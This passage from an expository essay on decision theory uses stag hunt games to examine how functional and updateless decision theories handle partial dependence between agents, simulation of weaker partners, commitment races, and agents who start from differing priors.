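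Relatedness suggests a way to reconcile degrees with FDT's all-or-nothing test. In the simplest model, where each individual has one copy of each gene, a sibling of a rare stag hunter either has the stag-hunting gene or doesn't, with equal probability, and the siblings' relatedness of 0.5 is an average over such pairs. Dependence between programs could work the same way. Each partner might either share the agent's function or not, and d would express the agent's uncertainty about which kind of partner it has met. The amoebae fit this picture less well, since the strength of binding itself varies between pairs of strains.

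### FDT agents in an evolving population

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* reports Noah Topper's simulation of whether FDT agents spread. They compete with CDT agents and simpler types in three games: the prisoner's dilemma, a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and a game in which players guess two-thirds of the average guess. Topper discusses EDT but leaves it out of the competition, citing its problems and unpopularity.

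The prisoner's dilemma comes closest to one. Two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who stand in for CDT agents. Before each game, each player receives a signal of its partner's type that is right 90% of the time. In each generation, the program pairs the agents at random 100 times. It then copies 1% of them, favouring high scorers, removes 1%, favouring low scorers, and changes 0.1% to a random type.

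FDT agents cooperate when the signal identifies their partner as another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation they averaged 6.8, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and over 750 generations they took over. When Topper weakened the signal to an accuracy of 60% or less, FDT agents never cooperated and did no better than defectors, but at about 65% they eventually became dominant. They also took over when CDT agents initially outnumbered them nine to one, but only if the simulation included mutation. Without it, the proportions stayed about the same.

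In the other games, the results were more mixed. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with randomly chosen rewards and accuracies, FDT agents quickly took over in three of the first six runs. In the guessing game, they ended up as about 78% of the population, and CDT agents made up the rest.

Topper's FDT agents use a signal much as green-beard carriers use a beard, but no type in the population acts as a false beard by sending the FDT signal while planning to defect. An agent that did would probably do well in the prisoner's dilemma, for the reason Gardner and West give.

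The simulation also provides little evidence about agents who are only partly alike, because all its FDT agents run the same procedure and differ only in the signals they receive. Topper does discuss two agents whose decisions are "80% correlated", which he takes to mean that the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability 0.8. Cooperating is then worth 5.8 and defecting 5.2. With the same partner, hunting stag is worth 3.2. But this probability is given in the problem, and Topper offers no method for calculating it from two programs. He suggests that a single number could represent either how similar two agents are or how sure they are of being exact copies. For an agent that has to choose with no further information, the two interpretations are equivalent.

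Suppose Topper's FDT agents played the stag hunt in a population that otherwise always hunted hare, and the signal wrongly identified 5% of hare hunters as FDT agents, as in the original game. An FDT agent that hunts stag when the signal identifies its partner as an FDT agent catches the stag only if the partner does follow FDT and has received the same signal about the agent. The chance of this reaches 75%, the point at which hunting stag earns as much as hunting hare, when about 22% of the population follows FDT. Below that share, FDT agents hunt hare and earn 3 like everyone else, so selection neither favours nor removes them. Unconditional stag hunters would need to make up 75% of the population to do as well as hare hunters.

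### Telling a smooth decline from a sharp one

*Logical Correlation* notes that there is no established way to estimate logical correlation. An experiment could still show how quickly the match between programs declines as one of them is changed. An experimenter could make many copies of a program, each with a known number of changes, and run the copies and the original on the same set of hunts, including some where the original chooses stag and some where it chooses hare. The strength of a copy's dependence would be how much more often it hunts stag in the first group than in the second. If the copy hunts stag most of the time whatever the original does, this difference will be small, even if the two often agree.

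The average over all copies could show whether dependence declines in a straight line or a curve. After 80 changes, dependence would be 0.2 if each change removed one percentage point, or about 0.45 if each removed 1% of what remained.

The average dependence could not show whether individual copies lose their dependence gradually. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking the dependence completely and otherwise does nothing. After 40 changes, about 67% of copies would still follow the original on every hunt and the rest would not follow it at all. If the dependence had instead weakened gradually in every copy, each might follow the original on about 67% of hunts. The average is 0.67 in both cases, so the experimenter would have to examine the copies one by one to tell which had happened.

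The difference matters to an agent that can inspect its partner. Suppose partners who don't follow the agent hunt hare. If every partner follows the agent 67% of the time, hunting stag is worth about 2.7, and the agent should always hunt hare. If two-thirds of partners always follow the agent and the rest never do, an agent that can tell them apart should hunt stag with the first group and hare with the second, for an average of about 3.7.

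The result would also depend on which changes the experimenter counted. The amoeba study would have found no pattern if it had compared only whole genomes. Similarly, including irrelevant changes, such as the one to the near twin's fingernail, could hide a steep decline caused by changes to the part that makes the decision. Even within that part, two changes might cancel each other out or do more damage together than separately.

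Letting a hunter learn d from its own random experiments would be less reliable. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying to be a security guard whose interviewer can judge character extremely well or read their source code. The applicant might get away with stealing on a rare random impulse, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might not think it worth punishing, but wouldn't be hired with a settled policy of stealing. Random experiments could also mislead a hunter whose partner reads its code. The partner doesn't expect the occasional random stag hunt and hunts hare, so the hunter's record suggests that d is zero, even though the partner would hunt stag if the hunter made stag its settled choice.

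A defender of FDT could still object that a high match rate doesn't show that two programs share a function. To test this, the experimenter could change a component in both programs and see whether their choices still matched, then change it in only one and see whether their choices differed. Earlier researchers did something similar with amoebae by swapping *tgrB1* and *tgrC1* between otherwise identical strains. Cells recognized and stuck to each other only when they had a matching pair of the two genes.

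## When one agent can simulate the other

A hunter with enough computing power can simulate its partner before it chooses. Doing so can leave an FDT or UDT agent worse off, because once the agent has worked out its partner's choice, it stops treating that choice as dependent on its own.

### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher devised the standard example, called "agent simulates predictor", and Vladimir Slepnev wrote it up in 2011. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who has much less computing power than the agent. She predicts the agent's choice by general reasoning about its code, for example by finding a short proof of what it will do. The agent can simulate her entire calculation and learn what she predicted.

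Suppose the agent simulates the predictor and learns her prediction before choosing. Whether the closed box is full or empty, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without following the agent's long calculation, because she only needs to see that an agent who knows her prediction will treat it as settled. She therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to simulate her would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

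If the closed box were transparent, a UDT 1.1 agent would choose its policy without updating on what it saw inside, and would still take one box. Simulating the predictor gives the agent the same information, but as the result of a calculation rather than an observation, and UDT 1.1 doesn't require the agent to disregard its own calculations.

Wei Dai described the same effect between two players whose programs are similar but not identical. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. If the second player updates on that move, it is no longer uncertain about the first player, and the correlation between them disappears. A UDT agent does not update, so the correlation survives unless the second player has enough computing power to work out the first player's move. In that case the second player defects, the first player expects this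 and defects too, and with Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs each gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

One participant objected that the simulation might yield no definite answer, because the first player's move might depend on the second's. The reply was that the stronger player can keep simulating until the weaker one runs out of time and has to choose something. Another objection was that the stronger player has no reason to provoke mutual defection. Dai answered that in his version of UDT the agent doesn't choose whether to simulate. Its "mathematical intuition" module determines how to work out the consequences of each option, and if that module always computes the most accurate answer it can, it will run the simulation whenever possible. Forbidding simulation altogether would not help either, since an agent that can simulate its opponent in a game like rock-paper-scissors clearly should.

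The agent might foresee the harm of simulating, and might prove that any choice based on a very long calculation will bring it only $1,000, but Slepnev's formal version of UDT gives it no way to act on such a proof. The harm comes from using the simulation's result, so the agent would need a rule for ignoring something it has validly proved. One suggestion, which its proposer was not sure would work, was to let the payoff derived in a proof depend on the proof's length. This might lead the agent to prefer a short proof that ends in $1,000,000.

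### The number game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a bargaining game in which the stronger player loses in the same way. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both receive nothing. A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate her completely. She knows almost nothing about UDT except that it predicts well. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because $1 is better than nothing. She writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

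She cannot safely write 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the human has something like an "epistemic high ground" or "first mover advantage", and they find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent. They credit the game to Slepnev, but a participant in the online discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* thinks this is a mistake and claims to have invented the game. The participant also believes that Drescher distilled his own problem from this game to capture part of what happens in real bargaining.

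The human has an advantage because her choice comes first in the order of reasoning, even if both players write at the same moment. The agent's calculation takes her number as an input, while hers uses only a general fact about the agent. Decision theorists call this order logical time, and a player moves logically first if its choice is the starting point for the other player's reasoning.

### A stag hunter that can simulate its partner

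Suppose a strong hunter can compute what a weaker partner will do and makes the best reply. If the partner hunts stag, the strong hunter gets 4 by joining in and 3 by hunting hare, so it joins in. If the partner hunts hare, the strong hunter does the same. The weaker partner can't simulate anything, but if it knows the strong hunter will reply this way, it can expect 4 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. It therefore hunts stag, and both get 4.

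The strong hunter and its partner would give different values for the dependence strength d, and both would be right. The strong hunter knows its partner's choice, which stays the same whichever animal the strong hunter imagines hunting, so its d is 0. The weaker partner knows that the strong hunter will copy it, so its d is 1. A pair of agents therefore does not always have a single dependence strength.

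FDT supports the weaker partner's reasoning, because the strong hunter runs the partner's function when making its own decision. If the partner supposes that its function returns hare, it must suppose that the simulation returns hare too. A CDT partner doesn't reason this way, because its act does not cause the simulation's result. The CDT partner still needs 75% confidence that the strong hunter will hunt stag.

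The table compares a simulator that replies to whatever it computes with one that fixes a rule before it simulates and lets its partner know the rule. The figures are the simulator's payoffs when its partner responds as well as possible.

| Game | Simulator makes the best reply | Simulator fixes the best rule first |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Number game | $1 | $9 |
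| Stag hunt | 4 | 4 |
| Lopsided stag hunt, in either role | 3 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the simulator's best rule is to cooperate if and only if its partner does. In the number game, its best rule is to write 9 whatever the human writes, which leaves her with at most $1. In the ordinary stag hunt, the simulator gains nothing by fixing a rule, because its best reply to a stag hunter is already to hunt stag, as its partner hopes.

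In the lopsided hunt, a shared stag is worth 6 to the large hunter and 2.5 to the small one, and the two don't hunt stag together whichever one simulates the other. If the small hunter is the simulator, its best reply to stag is hare, and a large partner who foresees this hunts hare. If the large hunter is the simulator, it would reply to stag with stag, but the small hunter prefers the 3 it gets from hare. Announcing a rule in advance doesn't help either, because no rule can raise the small hunter's share above 2.5.

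### Doubt and races to commit

Even in the ordinary stag hunt, the weaker partner has to believe that it is being simulated. Let s be the probability it gives to the strong hunter having simulated it and being ready to follow. Otherwise, it expects the strong hunter to hunt stag with probability q. Stag is then worth 4(s + (1 − s)q), which is the earlier formula with s in place of d. If s is 0.7 and q is 0, stag is worth 2.8, which is less than hare, so the partner hunts hare. The strong hunter can predict this but can't change its partner's belief, so it hunts hare as well, although it would have followed the partner to the stag.

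A strong hunter could remove the doubt by committing itself to stag in a way its partner can easily check. It would give up the safety of responding to its partner's choice, since a partner who failed to notice the commitment would still hunt hare. The commitment is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 75% likely to notice it and hunt stag.

The weaker hunter can also go wrong by trying to simulate the stronger one. The weaker hunter will run out of time, and the stronger one will have computed what it does at that point. If it falls back on hunting hare, both hunt hare.

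If both hunters try to move logically first, the result depends on what they commit to. They both get 4 if each commits to stag, expecting the other to follow. When choosing between the valley's two exits, they lose the stag if each commits to the east exit.

Dividing the meat is riskier. Suppose the stag is worth 8 in total, and before the hunt each hunter chooses, to one decimal place, the share it will insist on. If the shares add up to more than 8, the hunters quarrel and both get nothing. A hunter whose partner is sure to give way can insist on 4.9, because the partner will still prefer the remaining 3.1 to a hare. If the partner might instead insist on 4.9 too, insisting on 4.9 is better on average than accepting 3.1 only when the partner is more than about 63% likely to give way. If both hunters think the other is that likely to give way, both will insist on 4.9 and get nothing.

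This is a commitment race, and it gives each hunter a reason to settle its claim before learning what its partner will claim. But a hunter that commits early has thought little about its claim, and two hunters may bind themselves to incompatible claims because each avoided learning about the other's.

### Trust in the predictor's axioms

Patrick LaVictoire, one of Barasz's co-authors, worked out two formal versions of the agent simulates predictor problem for agents that act on proofs. The versions use two systems of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) and the stronger ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that whatever PA proves about a program is true, but PA cannot even prove that ZFC is consistent.

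The agent succeeds if it has the stronger axioms and the predictor has more computing power. The agent searches for ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, while the predictor searches all PA proofs. Because ZFC proves that PA is sound, the agent can prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor proves that it does. The agent first looks for a proof that some choice brings $1,001,000 and finds none. It then finds a proof that taking one box brings $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

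The agent fails if the predictor instead has stronger axioms but less computing power than the agent. The agent can trace the predictor's whole search, and PA proves either that the closed box is full or that it is empty. Either way, the agent proves that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than the contents of the closed box, so it takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent will take both boxes, so the predictor finds it and leaves the closed box empty.

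The failing agent is arguably right to take both boxes, since its axioms give it no reason to trust the predictor's proofs. A commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would earn nothing, instead of proving that it would earn $1,000,000. An agent that weighs the options by probability instead of proof has a similar weakness. It might treat its own choice of both boxes as evidence that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent, which would make her prediction worthless and taking both boxes the better choice.

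The failing arrangement should do no harm in the stag hunt. Suppose a cautious partner searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length and hunts stag only if it finds a proof that the agent hunts stag. The agent searches all PA proofs, so it can trace the partner's search, prove which animal the partner hunts, and hunt the same one. So if the partner finds a proof that the agent hunts stag, the agent does hunt stag, and ZFC has a short proof of this conditional. If the length limit is large enough, the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that the partner finds a proof that the agent hunts stag, and both hunt stag.

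In both games, the weaker player can work out by a short argument that the simulator will make the best reply to whatever move it computes. The predictor in Newcomb's problem therefore leaves the box empty, while the partner in the stag hunt hunts stag.

### Choosing a policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposes a remedy for agents that reason with logical inductors, whose probabilities for mathematical claims improve the longer they run. At an early stage, the agent uses its rough probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the better probabilities from a later stage and returns an action. The agent can keep thinking, but the policy it chose early determines how it uses its later conclusions.

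Suppose a predictor can follow the first 1,000 steps of the agent's reasoning, and the agent can run for a million steps. If the agent chooses its policy at step 100, it does not yet know the prediction, and it expects the box to be full if its policy is to take one box. It therefore chooses that policy, and the predictor can work this out and fill the box. If the agent waits until step 10,000, it will already have simulated the predictor, and the predictor can't follow its reasoning that far.

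The best policy depends on how the predictor responds. If she fills the box whenever the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box, the agent can take both boxes just under 5% of the time, which adds almost $50 to its average payoff. If she fills it with an amount proportional to that likelihood, the agent does best by always taking one box. Demski also points out that logical induction merges LaVictoire's two kinds of strength into one, because an inductor with enough computing power learns to trust stronger axioms.

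On this view, the dependence between two programs changes as an agent thinks. Early on, a hunter may believe that its partner is 80% likely to hunt stag if the hunter does and 30% likely if the hunter does not, so d is 0.5. After the hunter has simulated its partner, d is 0. Demski argues that a problem looks different at each level of processing power and that none of these views is the correct one, although some stages have most of the properties people want from a theory of what would have happened.

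The remedy depends on choosing the right stage, and Demski gives no rule for this. If the stage is too early, the agent's beliefs are chaotic, and if it is too late, the agent already knows things it would do better to ignore. His results cover only what the agent converges to in the long run, and an earlier stage slows that convergence. He calls the method "just a dirty trick". Richard Ngo asked whether a still earlier stage could decide how to use the early one, but the same question would then arise about that stage. Demski replied that it seemed better to respect human intuitions about what to ignore, because an agent that ignores too much of what it has worked out may give up control to agents that do not exist, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

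The method also leaves open what happens when two agents choose their policies at different stages, which Demski expects to change the outcome dramatically. Suppose that in the number game one player fixes its policy at step 100 and the other at step 500. If the second player can work out by step 500 that the first will write 9, its best policy is to write 1. Each player would therefore like to choose at an earlier stage than the other, which means stopping its reasoning sooner.

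Demski guesses that in the prisoner's dilemma such agents might cooperate slightly more often than they expect their partner to. Two agents that both do this push each other towards full cooperation, but this isn't stable, because either would gain by cooperating a little less. In the stag hunt it is stable. If the agent hunts stag with probability p and its partner does so with a probability ε higher, the agent's average payoff is 4p(p + ε) + 3(1 − p) as long as p + ε is at most 1. The payoff is 3 if the agent never hunts stag and peaks at 4 if it always does, so the agent has no reason to hunt stag less often.

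The method fails on a problem called Troll Bridge, however early the agent chooses. In stag hunt terms, the partner hunts stag with the agent unless the agent's choice of stag is one of its rare random experiments, in which case the partner hunts hare. Hunting stag deliberately would bring 4. But if the agent had a proof that hunting stag brings 0, it would hunt stag only as an experiment, so the partner would hunt hare and the agent would indeed get 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent eventually finds such a proof and settles on hare. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays this, because the early stage also improves over time. Demski had not checked the argument in detail but was fairly confident of it.

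In a later exchange, a participant suggested that an agent could learn when to decide early by spending part of its thinking time on many smaller problems of the same kind, drawn at random. It might notice that agents who fix some choices early do better, but it might notice too late. Another participant replied with a model in which a weak predictor succeeds only if the agent runs no computationally demanding programs. Over many rounds, the agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor also cooperates. This requires the agent to take seriously the idea that merely running a program can affect the world.

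### Choosing among models

When an inductor agent can simulate its predictor, its random experiments mislead it, because the weaker predictor cannot foresee them. Whenever the agent experiments with taking both boxes, it gets $1,000 more than it would have by taking one, so it learns that taking both always pays better. It shifts to taking both, the predictor foresees the shift, and the agent ends up with $1,000 a round.

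Asymptotic decision theory is designed to avoid such experiments. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains, the agent has a list of models, each of which gives a payoff for any strategy. It discards the models that predict the wrong payoff for its actual behaviour. From the rest, it picks the model with the highest possible payoff and follows the best strategy in that model. In the true model of agent simulates predictor, a strategy of always taking one box appears in both the agent's choice and the prediction, so the model gives a payoff of $1,000,000 and the agent earns it.

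The same optimism can lead agents in a stag hunt to switch from hare to stag. Suppose an agent and its partner both hunt hare, and the agent has two models, one in which the partner always hunts hare and one in which the partner follows the agent. Both models correctly predict a payoff of 3 for hunting hare, so the agent keeps both, and it tries stag because the second model predicts a payoff of 4. If the partner does follow, they go on hunting stag. If not, the agent gets 0, rejects the second model, and goes back to hare.

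The optimism is dangerous if the list of models is infinite. The write-up gives the example of a button that delivers an electric shock. One model predicts that the button will start to give rewards after one shock, another after two, and so on. Some model always predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent keeps pressing. The method also treats each choice separately instead of planning a sequence, and an agent using it does not pay in counterfactual mugging.

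A theorem that the agent would do at least as well as every strategy on its list turned out to be false. In one counterexample, two players have to make the same move, and the opponent chooses with the same probabilities as the agent. Always playing the first move wins every time, and so does always playing the second, so the two strategies tie. The original version of the method responds to a tie by mixing the strategies equally, and the players then match only half the time. If the hunters had two valleys with a stag in each and chose between them this way, they would average 2, which is less than they would get by hunting hare.

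### Is the problem fair?

No decision theory can do well in every problem, because someone could always punish the agents that use it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a problem as fair if the outcome depends on what the agent decides, or on predictions of what it decides, and not on how it reaches the decision. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong asked whether Drescher's problem passes this test. The predictor can only follow an agent whose algorithm is simple enough, so two agents who would both take one box might find different amounts in it. The same objection could apply to a stag hunt in which one hunter joins only partners whose reasoning it can follow.

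One participant replied that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real-world problem. The participant also saw no reason to adopt a definition of fairness that excludes Drescher's problem, since a theory could apparently handle it without doing worse elsewhere. Leong's intuition was that doing well on such problems means doing badly on others. The participant answered that if one theory did well on these problems and another on the rest, an agent could identify the problem and then apply the right theory, and this procedure would itself be a decision theory that does well on both kinds of problem.

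That answer assumes that the agent can identify the problem without any computation. If an agent needs 10,000 steps to find out that it is facing a weak predictor, it has already thought for longer than the predictor can simulate.

Another participant had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, based on single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. Agent simulates predictor fits none of them, and the participant knew of no such class for ordinary programs without an oracle. A different reply was to imagine the problem repeated many times, so that the predictor eventually learns the agent's policy from earlier rounds, whatever the agent's source code. The outcome would then depend only on that policy. This makes the repeated problem look fair, but it doesn't obviously help in a single encounter. An agent that knows which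 round is last also has no later rounds to influence, and the same reasoning can then apply to earlier rounds.

Yudkowsky and Soares's test may also be too weak. In an example from the write-up on asymptotic decision theory, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes a particular theory would not choose. One of the boxes is shiny and worth $10 in itself. The problem passes the test because the payoff depends only on which box an agent takes. Yet an agent that follows the targeted theory never gets the $1,000, while a rival can follow the same reasoning and then take the other box. The write-up proposes counting a problem as fair only if the agent would not have done better by believing it was in a different world. It also discusses a conjecture that asymptotic decision theory does well whenever all the models on its list meet this condition. Attempts to prove and disprove the conjecture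 both failed, and the write-up suggests that it is more likely false than true.

A theorem about ordinary programs, with limited computing power and no oracle, would settle the dispute. It would need to define a class of fair problems that includes agent simulates predictor and the number game, and give a procedure that does at least as well across the class as any other procedure with the same resources. Finding two problems that are both fair by the same definition, and proving that no program can do well at both, would instead confirm Leong's intuition.

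A stag hunt between agents of unequal power needs a stronger theorem than Newcomb's problem, because both hunters, not just one, can gain by choosing the stage at which they fix their policies. The theorem would have to determine when each hunter fixes its policy, given that the other is also choosing when to fix its own. It would also have to show whether the two then hunt stag even if the weaker hunter starts out less than 75% confident that the stronger one will follow.

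## When updateless agents start from different priors

Two hunters might fix different policies even if they agreed on when to fix them. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, so two agents that run the same procedure can choose different policies if their priors differ.

Agents that update replace their priors as evidence comes in, and two such agents who see the same evidence usually end up with similar beliefs. An updateless agent can also respond to evidence, but it always compares policies using its original prior.

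This can happen in the lopsided hunt, where an agent adopts the policy of hunting stag in both positions only if its prior for being the small hunter is below about 86%. If a hunter with a prior of 80% turns out small and one with a prior of 90% turns out large, the first hunts stag alone and gets nothing. Their policies still differ even though both can now see who is small and no longer disagree about any fact.

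### A hunt for a herd that may not be there

Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hunting hare yields 3. Hunting stag together yields 6 if a herd is in the valley and 0 if not, and hunting stag alone always yields 0. One hunter's prior for the herd is 0.6 and the other's is 0.4. Each compares both hunting stag with both hunting hare. The first values hunting stag together at 3.6 and so hunts stag, while the second values it at 2.4 and so hunts hare. The first hunter gets nothing, even if the herd is there, because it hunts stag alone.

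Now suppose both hunters will see a signal, such as tracks at the ford, that is right 80% of the time. The table gives each policy's value under each hunter's prior, assuming both hunters follow that policy.

| Policy | Value at prior 0.6 | Value at prior 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always hunt stag | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Always hunt hare | 3 | 3 |
| Hunt stag if the signal is good, hare if it is bad | 4.2 | 3.6 |
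| Hunt stag if the signal is bad, hare if it is good | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Both hunters now prefer the same policy, so they coordinate. After a good signal, hunting stag together is worth about 5.1 by the first hunter's beliefs and 4.4 by the second's, both above 3. After a bad signal, it is worth about 1.6 and 0.9, both below 3. The hunters still disagree about the herd, but not by enough to change what either does.

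With this signal, any two hunters whose priors lie between 0.2 and 0.8 choose the same policy. A weaker signal narrows the range, and if the signal is right less than 60% of the time, hunters with priors of 0.6 and 0.4 choose different policies again. More signals widen the range. Hunters with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 act differently after a single signal, whatever it shows. After twenty independent signals, they act differently only if exactly ten are good, which happens about 0.2% of the time.

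In this hunt, an updateless agent acts exactly as an updating one would, because its choice after one signal doesn't affect its payoff after another.

### When shared evidence doesn't help

The signal helps only if the hunters can wait for it. If they must leave at dawn and the tracks appear at noon, neither can base its choice on the tracks, and the first hunter again hunts stag alone.

The hunters also have to agree on what the signal means. A hunter who thinks the tracks are right only 20% of the time will hunt stag after a bad signal and hare after a good one. This hunter never hunts stag on the same day as one who trusts the tracks, and seeing more tracks drives their beliefs further apart.

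Evidence about the herd also doesn't help if the hunters have different levels of confidence in each other. Suppose one is 90% sure that its partner will follow the signal and the other is only 60% sure. After a good signal, the first values hunting stag at about 4.6 and the second at about 2.6, so they fail to meet.

Such a disagreement may persist even after a player sees what the other does. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) gives an example based on Chicken. A predictor who knows Alice's policy perfectly drives towards her and moves first. A normal predictor best-responds to her policy, while a "crazy" one always drives straight. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash.

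If Alice's policy is to drive straight no matter what, a normal predictor swerves, so she crashes only with a crazy one. Her expected payoff is −10c, where c is her prior that the predictor is crazy. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor drives straight, both kinds of predictor drive straight and she gets −1. So Alice should refuse to swerve if c is below 10%.

An updateless Alice with a prior of 5% therefore refuses to swerve, and one with a prior of 20% swerves. If the Alice with the 5% prior sees the predictor drive straight, she can work out that it must be crazy, since a normal one would have swerved. She crashes anyway because she chose her policy by the probability she started with, whereas an agent that updated would swerve.

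### No rule for how much to depend on others

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto 2024) generalizes this problem as a trade-off between learning and commitment. An agent that lets its action depend on what the other player does can make the best reply, but it also gives the other player power over its action. An agent that ignores the other player keeps its bargaining power but may crash. Soto argues that no rule can set the right amount of dependence for every agent regardless of its beliefs, because that amount depends on how likely the other player is to give way, which each agent has to judge by its own prior.

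Working out what the other player will probably do has the same effect as observing it, so agents who expect others to give way may rush to commit before thinking further.

One proposed rule is to learn everything first and then decide which information to use. Soto answers that if this decision depends on what the agent has learned, the other player can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is just following its prior.

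A commenter on Soto's post proposed that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on observations. This rule would never discourage clear thinking, and it would still allow cooperation in most realistic cases. Soto doubted that the two kinds of information can be sharply distinguished. He also pointed out that other agents might not follow the rule and might exploit those who did, a loss the commenter was willing to accept.

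Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent learns freely rather than avoiding information. He argued that it reacts to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted, so knowing more can't hurt it. Soto agreed with the description but said the earlier self still has to choose which later actions will depend on which discoveries. If agents with different priors make that choice differently, they can fail to coordinate.

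Soto's trade-off matters less in the ordinary stag hunt, where the best reply suits both hunters, than in a hunt where they must also divide the meat. There, how firmly a hunter should refuse a small share depends on its prior about the partner's demands.

### The prior selection problem

Game theorists usually avoid such disagreements by assumption. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for games in which players have private information, all players share one prior over what that information might be. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020), Clifton points out that AI systems built by different developers may not share a prior. He calls the difficulty of getting them to share one the "prior selection problem".

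In his example, a threatener who may or may not be committed to carrying out its threat demands resources from a target. Suppose the target loses 3 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out, so it gives in if it thinks the threatener is more than 30% likely to be committed. Suppose also that the target puts this probability at 20%, but the threatener believes the target puts it at 40%. A committed threatener expects the target to give in, so it makes the threat. The target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and both get their worst outcome.

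If they shared a prior and knew it, no threat would be carried out. At 40%, the target would give in, and at 20%, the threatener would foresee the refusal and make no threat. A threat is carried out only when the threatener is wrong about the target's beliefs.

Clifton suggests that developers could agree in advance on how their systems should form a common prior, at least for high-stakes encounters. They could agree on a measure of how well a probability fits the data both systems have seen, and have both systems use the best-fitting value. Two hunters, for example, might agree to use a shared log of past mornings. If the herd was there on 11 mornings out of 20, both would use 0.55, value hunting stag together at 3.3 and hunt it. Averaging the priors the systems report wouldn't work, because each has a reason to misreport. The target of a threat, for example, would understate its belief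 that the threatener is committed.

One commenter replied that developers who could agree on all this might as well build a single agent, and that the problem arises only when agents don't know who their partner is. Another answered that an agent may know a lot about its partner and still fail to coordinate, since the agents may meet in far more situations than their developers can discuss. Clifton notes that agents might disagree about more than probabilities, and might even disagree about what game they are playing. He leaves open how an agent should decide whether to use the agreed method in a particular encounter.

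### Scoring joint policies together

In another reply to Soto, a commenter on his post suspected that updateless agents should consider all players' policies together and score each combination by a rule from social choice theory, the study of how groups should combine their members' preferences. Agents with different aims could then coordinate, provided they agreed on how to resolve conflicts.

The best-known rule, due to the economist John Harsanyi, is to maximize a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that this rule is unsuitable for members with different beliefs and extends it to them. The extended rule uses each member's own prior to calculate that member's expected payoff. As observations come in, it gives more weight to the members whose priors better predicted those observations. In the herd example with the 80%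 signal, the first hunter assigned a good signal a probability of 0.56 and the second assigned it 0.44. If they start with equal weights, a good signal shifts their weights to 56% and 44%.

The rule can lead the hunters to coordinate when their separate calculations don't. Suppose the signal is right only 55% of the time. Given their different priors, the first hunter expects to do best if both always hunt stag, and the second expects to do best if both always hunt hare. The table adds a third policy, hunting stag only after a good signal.

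| Joint policy | Value to the first hunter | Value to the second hunter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stag | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Always hare | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Stag only after a good signal | 3.45 | 2.85 | 6.3 |

The rule selects the third policy, but the second hunter expects 2.85 from it and can get 3 by hunting hare, so it has no reason to agree. The first hunter can solve this by promising to hand over 1 unit whenever they catch the stag. It then expects 3.12 and the second expects 3.07, so both do better than with hare. The promise lowers the first hunter's expected payoff by 0.33 under its own prior and raises the second's by only 0.22, because the second thinks the stag less likely. This is still enough, since the second needed only 0.15 more to match hare and the first could give up as much as 0.45 before hare became the better choice.

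Economists have found that combining beliefs directly is harder. According to *Robust Social Planning* (2025), a planner who can choose which beliefs to use when maximizing welfare will use one individual's and ignore all the mixtures. In the herd example, the planner would use 0.6, because that makes everyone's stag look most valuable. The paper gets a workable rule by having the planner follow the group only where every member unambiguously prefers one policy to another. With the 80% signal, hunting stag only after a good signal meets this condition, because it is the best policy for every prior from 0.4 to 0.6.

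*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) warns that agreement between people with different beliefs can also be superficial. Two hunters might both want to go to the east valley, one because he believes the herd is there and the other because he wants a quiet day and believes the herd is elsewhere. At least one will be disappointed, so their agreement is a poor reason for going.

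Soto had pointed out earlier in the same exchange that such proposals run into difficulty when agents disagree about what is fair. The commenter had suggested that an agent in Chicken should first try to agree on a fair joint policy. If its opponent had instead committed to driving straight, the agent should also drive straight, often enough to make the opponent regret not coordinating. Soto asked why the opponent wouldn't punish ideas of fairness that differ from its own. The commenter then described a program that, when agreement fails, holds the opponent's expected payoff slightly below what the program considers fair, which gives the opponent a reason to accept the program's idea of fairness. But which idea of fairness a program should insist on still depends on its prior about what others will accept.

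### Revising the prior

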